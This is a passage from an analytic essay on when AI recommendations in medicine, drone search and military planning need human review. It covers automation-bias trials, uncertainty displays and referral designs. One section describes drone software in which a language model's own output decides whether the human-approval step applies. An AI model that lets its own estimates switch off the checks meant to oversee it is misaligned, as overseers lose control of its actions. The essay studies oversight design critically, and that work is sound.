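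Premise 1 seems too broad, because no bound is certain to hold and a doctor's judgement comes with no bound at all. If the possibility of failure ruled out authority, nobody could authorise anything. The premise therefore needs a specific reason for doubt, such as a new population, changed equipment or a rule that selects unusual cases. It is much weaker where a trial has tested the system in the setting where it will be used. Sánchez cites an autonomous program that screens for diabetic eye disease. In a trial with 900 people, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, and no specialist re-read the images. Both results met the targets set in advance. The program still missed about one case in eight, so whether it should act alone also depends on how many cases the available alternative would miss.

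### Grave errors and the cost of waiting

Blocking an action can also do grave and irreversible harm, which is a serious objection to premise 2 because the premise assumes that withholding is safe. The approval limit accounts for this if $B$ includes the harm that the action prevents. When an antibiotic is likely to save a patient's life, $B$ may be as large as $L$, which raises the limit to 50%. Premise 2 therefore supports caution only when an error would do more harm than not acting.

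The limit also depends on whether a wrong approval can be reversed in time. Suppose physicians review approvals the next day and catch 80% of the wrong ones before they do any harm. The average loss from a wrong approval then falls from 99 to about 20, and the limit rises from 1% to nearly 5%. This is a good argument for reviewing renewals of a mild skin cream after approval, but not for doing the same with drugs that can cause serious bleeding within a day.

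As for premise 5, advice does not always cause delay. Sánchez describes a randomised trial at four stroke centres in which software detected blocked arteries on scans and messaged the team. Among the 243 patients who had the clot removed, treatment came about 11 minutes sooner with the software, although doctors still made the decision. Premise 5 is false when even a few seconds are too long, as in the fighter aircraft that pulls itself out of a dive, and designers then have to rely on verified limits.

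### What the person knows

In some tasks the system may be more accurate than its reviewer. Sánchez reports a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%. If a reviewer is less accurate than the system and has no further information, overruling the system will usually make the decision worse.

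But written cases give the physician and the model the same facts, so this trial excluded the knowledge that premise 3 is about. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient, ask another question or remember how the patient reacted to a drug last year. A hospital that relies on premise 3 should be able to name the facts its reviewers have and the system lacks. If reviewers have only the same image or record as the system, the premise depends on their skill alone.

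Experience with a system does not reliably add to that knowledge. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The physicians saw the outcome of each treatment, which gave them enough information to discover the error. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports that they still judged the drug highly effective for one group and only moderately effective for the other. Physicians made the same mistake in a second experiment, where patients recovered as often without the drug as with it.

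The evidence doesn't support DHInsights' claim that this is "professional laziness". Lay participants in an earlier study made similar errors, and Vinas attributes them to a general tendency to see causes where there are none.

### Automation bias among doctors

Researchers have tested premise 4 the most. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a 2025 randomised trial from Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

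The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. If the errors affected only the three cases in which they appeared, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

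The trial had no group without AI advice, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It also had no untrained group, so it does not show whether training reduced automation bias, though training did not prevent it.

Experience gives only partial protection. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong:

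| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with correct suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a system in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but it cannot show how often it does so in hospitals.

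Agreement with a wrong suggestion does not prove that the suggestion caused the mistake, because doctors make many of the same mistakes unaided. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Spain conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions only in a random selection, which let the researchers separate mistakes caused by the suggestions from those the doctors would have made anyway.

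When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations where they could see it and 19 of 47 where it was hidden. After adjustment, the rates were 55.8% and 38.8%. The interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 36.8 points, so the study cannot rule out that the advice had no effect on these errors. Counting only agreement would have attributed all 29 mistakes to the AI, although many would probably have happened anyway.

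The assistant also helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the AI's suggestions and 62.3% without them. Doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up, so the benefit over ordinary practice may be smaller. The company that makes the assistant is among the authors' listed affiliations.

The AI raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points in the easiest quarter. This pattern is partly an artefact, because the researchers defined a case as easy if the unaided doctors had solved it. A case that those doctors solved by luck counts as easy, and doctors with the AI then seem to do worse on it.

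Other studies have found less automation bias. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less but still accepted half of them. The study contrasts this with an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied mainly on themselves and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics. A classifier could barely tell whether doctors' notes came from consultations with or without the chatbot's support, which the paper presents as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but notes that look alike on average could still contain a few errors adopted from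 the chatbot.

The type of decision may explain some of these differences. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) reports experiments in which lay users were most likely to over-rely on AI when decisions were difficult and after repeated use. Explaining which features had led to a recommendation reduced over-reliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones. People often need the same knowledge to check an explanation as they would to decide without it. Operators' independent judgement is therefore weakest when they most want a second opinion.

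Zhang's alternative is to support the steps that lead to a decision and hold back any recommendation until late in the process. He studied this with pilots choosing another airport during a flight. Sánchez suggests that clinicians list possible diagnoses themselves before consulting the system. Both proposals could make premise 4 more plausible, but Sánchez notes that nobody has yet evaluated how such practices affect diagnostic performance.

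### Showing people the uncertainty

Another remedy is to tell people when a recommendation is doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial in which 72 trained physicians worked with six written cases, three of which came with deliberately wrong advice from ChatGPT. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three language models and shown with a red, amber or green light. The group with these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

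The signal can help only if the three models detect the error. They may detect errors that a researcher has inserted more easily than errors they would have made themselves. If all three would have made the same error, the light will be green and may make doctors more confident in the wrong answer.

Conformal prediction offers a more formal signal, a set of possible answers with a stated coverage. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested such sets in a randomised trial with participants whom they recruited online. Each participant worked on one of three tasks and received either no help, the model's three most likely labels, or a conformal set. The researchers set the target coverage of the conformal sets to match that of the three-label sets:

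| Task | Model's first choice correct | Coverage, three labels | Coverage, conformal set | Average size of conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions in online comments | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Types of names in sentences | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

In all three tasks, participants shown conformal sets were more accurate than those shown three labels. Cresswell and colleagues conclude that people use the uncertainty conveyed by a set's size. But the conformal sets were also shorter on average, so part of the gain may have come from having fewer wrong options to consider. Many real systems display the model's first choice with a probability, but no group saw this. Participants also learned the correct answer after each decision, which doctors often don't. The tasks required no special expertise, whereas the argument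 for review depends on doctors' special knowledge.

Designers also have to decide whether a person may choose an answer outside the set. Cresswell and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Straitouri and colleagues that forbids this and adjusts the coverage to make the expert as accurate as possible. Its first test used simulated experts. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez then compared people who had to choose from the set with people who did not.

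The restriction gives the system a veto over every answer outside the set. Suppose the set contains the right answer 95% of the time, and people who must choose from the set pick the right answer in 90% of those cases. Their accuracy is $0.95 \cdot 0.90 = 85.5\%$. Suppose people with a free choice pick correctly in only 88% of those cases, but find the right answer in 30% of the cases where the set misses it. Their accuracy is $0.95 \cdot 0.88 + 0.05 \cdot 0.30 = 85.1\%$, almost the same. The restriction lowers accuracy if people often find the right answer when the set misses it, which is the assumption in premise 3.

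A prediction set can be less useful than a probability for deciding whether to approve or block an action. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use of a prediction set is "underdefined". If a set contains both "harmless" and "harmful", a doctor cannot tell whether the probability of harm is 2% or 40%. A set with 95% coverage that contains only "harmless" does not show that the probability is below the 1% limit. If an estimate of 0.4% is calibrated, harm occurs in 0.4% of the cases with that estimate, so the doctor can compare it directly with the limit. Sets are better suited to open questions, such as which diagnoses a doctor should consider.

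### When review adds errors

The earlier formula $e\,(1-c)$, for a share $e$ of wrong outputs of which a reviewer catches a share $c$, leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. If the reviewer also wrongly reverses a share $w$ of the correct outputs, the final error rate is

$$e\,(1-c) + (1-e)\,w.$$

With $e = 1\%$, $c = 50\%$ and $w = 1\%$, the error rate after review is $0.5\% + 0.99\% \approx 1.5\%$. This is half again as high as the system's own rate, even though the reviewer catches half of its errors. Because correct outputs outnumber errors by 99 to 1, review lowers the rate only if the reviewer wrongly reverses fewer than about 0.5% of correct outputs. If the system were wrong in 20% of cases, the same reviewer would reduce the rate to 10.8%. Review therefore becomes harder to justify by error rates alone as systems improve.

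But the two kinds of error may do very different amounts of harm. Suppose the system recommends approving 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that a wrong approval carries a loss of 99 while a wrong refusal carries a loss of 1. Without review, the total loss is 9,900. With review, 50 harmful requests are still approved and 99 harmless ones are refused, for a total loss of $4{,}950 + 99 = 5{,}049$. Review raises the number of errors from 100 to 149 but nearly halves the loss. It is worthwhile if the labour and delay add a loss of less than about 0.49 per request, or roughly half the benefit of a harmless approval.

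An operator could therefore abolish a useful review by measuring only accuracy, or keep a harmful one by measuring only caught errors. How often reviewers overrule the system is not enough to show whether their review is useful either. As Sánchez points out, a rate near zero may mean that they accept everything uncritically or that the system is accurate.

### Referring only the uncertain cases

A system can also decide the clear cases itself and refer the rest to a person. Suppose that 80 of the 100 harmful requests are among the 2,000 about which the system is least certain, and the same reviewer checks only those:

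| Design | Errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 9,900 |
| Review of all 10,000 requests | 149 | 5,049 |
| Review of the least certain 2,000 | 79 | 5,959 |

Referral produces the fewest errors and achieves about 80% of the possible reduction in loss with a fifth of the work. Its weakness is that the system confidently approves 20 harmful requests, which no reviewer sees. That number rises if the system's confidence poorly predicts its errors. EndoGov's simulated referral policy avoided this problem only by sending most patients to a clinician.

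The best clinical evidence for adjusting review to estimated risk comes from breast-cancer screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram, while two read every mammogram in the control group. Sánchez reports that in the trial of 105,934 women, screening with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with the AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, so the AI group did not have more missed cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. A radiologist still read every image, so the results support reducing review of low-risk images but not eliminating it.

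People may treat the absence of a flag as an all-clear. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening specialists read 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, their median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% without the AI. The study is small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that a light review of unflagged cases may catch less than the reviewers' unaided performance would predict.

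Referral also depends on what triggers it. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes drones that search for missing people. When a drone finds a possible clue, a language model assesses it, and the drone can ignore it, change its own route, request help from other drones or defer to a human operator. In one example, the missing cyclist rode a red bicycle and the drone found a blue one. The model called the blue bicycle relevant once and irrelevant once when asked the same question twice.

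The software converts the model's confidence from "high", "medium" and "low" into 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. These numbers are convenient for calculation, but the conversion does not calibrate them. The language model also lists the tasks that need a person, such as approving a flight into prohibited airspace, and the software skips the approval step if the list contains no such decision. The model therefore determines whether the safeguard applies, which is one way an estimate can override a rule. For prohibited airspace, a fixed map would be a safer trigger.

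### Military decision support

Premises 1 and 2 are strongest in war, where premise 4 is often weakest. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviews AI tools that help commanders make decisions. Some tools map friendly and enemy forces, others propose artillery targets or courses of action, and some are meant to forecast whether a plan will succeed. The review excludes software that controls weapons directly, such as missile guidance.

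Supporters of these tools point out that commanders must make life-and-death decisions before they have complete information about the enemy, supplies, terrain and weather, and that this information keeps changing. Software can combine more of it than a staff can, and some tasks are narrow enough to test, such as calculating which ground a sniper can see from a given position. Armed forces also want to decide faster than their opponents. Japan's defence plan aims to use AI to speed up decisions by 2027, and an Australian defence report predicts that adversaries with such tools will need much less time to decide. Supporters can add that exhausted officers make terrible mistakes too, and that a tool that correctly identifies a hospital may prevent an attack on it.

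Critics point first to the lack of validation. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, other than physics-based ones, have ever been adequately validated. A model may also fail in a new place. One trained to recognise flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Probasco and colleagues are especially wary of language models that vendors present as all-purpose assistants, because operators are likely to use them for tasks on which nobody has tested them.

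Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect data. Someone who has tossed a fair coin thousands of times knows the probability of heads almost exactly but still cannot predict the next toss. An enemy's next move is even harder to predict, because the enemy can change plans in response to the forecasts. Probasco and colleagues quote a Russian statement expressing hope that AI will eliminate uncertainty in assessing a situation. They consider this impossible in most real settings.

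Forecasts of consequences are also hard to check afterwards. Meteorologists can compare each day's forecast with the weather, but a commander who is told that an attack has an 80% chance of success sees only one outcome and never learns how the rejected plans would have turned out. To show with 95% confidence that strikes of a certain kind harm civilians in at most 1% of cases, investigators would need about 300 comparable strikes without such harm. They would also have to establish what happened at every site, and during a war they often cannot reach the sites. A precise estimate of civilian harm may then rest almost entirely on untested assumptions.

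Time pressure makes it harder for a person to correct such estimates. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had an average of 12 minutes per case, independent references and training in the faults of language models, but flawed advice still misled them. An officer under attack may have only seconds to decide. If the same software draws the map and recommends the target, the officer also has no independent information to check the recommendation against.

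Probasco and colleagues would allow these tools, but they ask commanders to establish a system's tested scope, whether its data support its conclusions, and how well the operator and the machine work together. They also advise extra scrutiny for any prediction that does not rest on well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data. By that standard, software can reasonably calculate the path of an incoming missile, and engineers can test it thoroughly enough to let it trigger a defence when nobody has time to decide, but a forecast of how an enemy government will react to an attack should at most be one piece of information among others.

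The selection of human targets is harder, because the recommendation looks like an ordinary classification but an error may cause a death that nobody ever investigates. Commanders should therefore require evidence from a separate source before a strike, and if there is no time to obtain it, they should hold fire unless waiting would itself lead to deaths. A less careful opponent will act faster, which is a real advantage when the recommendations are good, but without validation, neither side can know whether they are.
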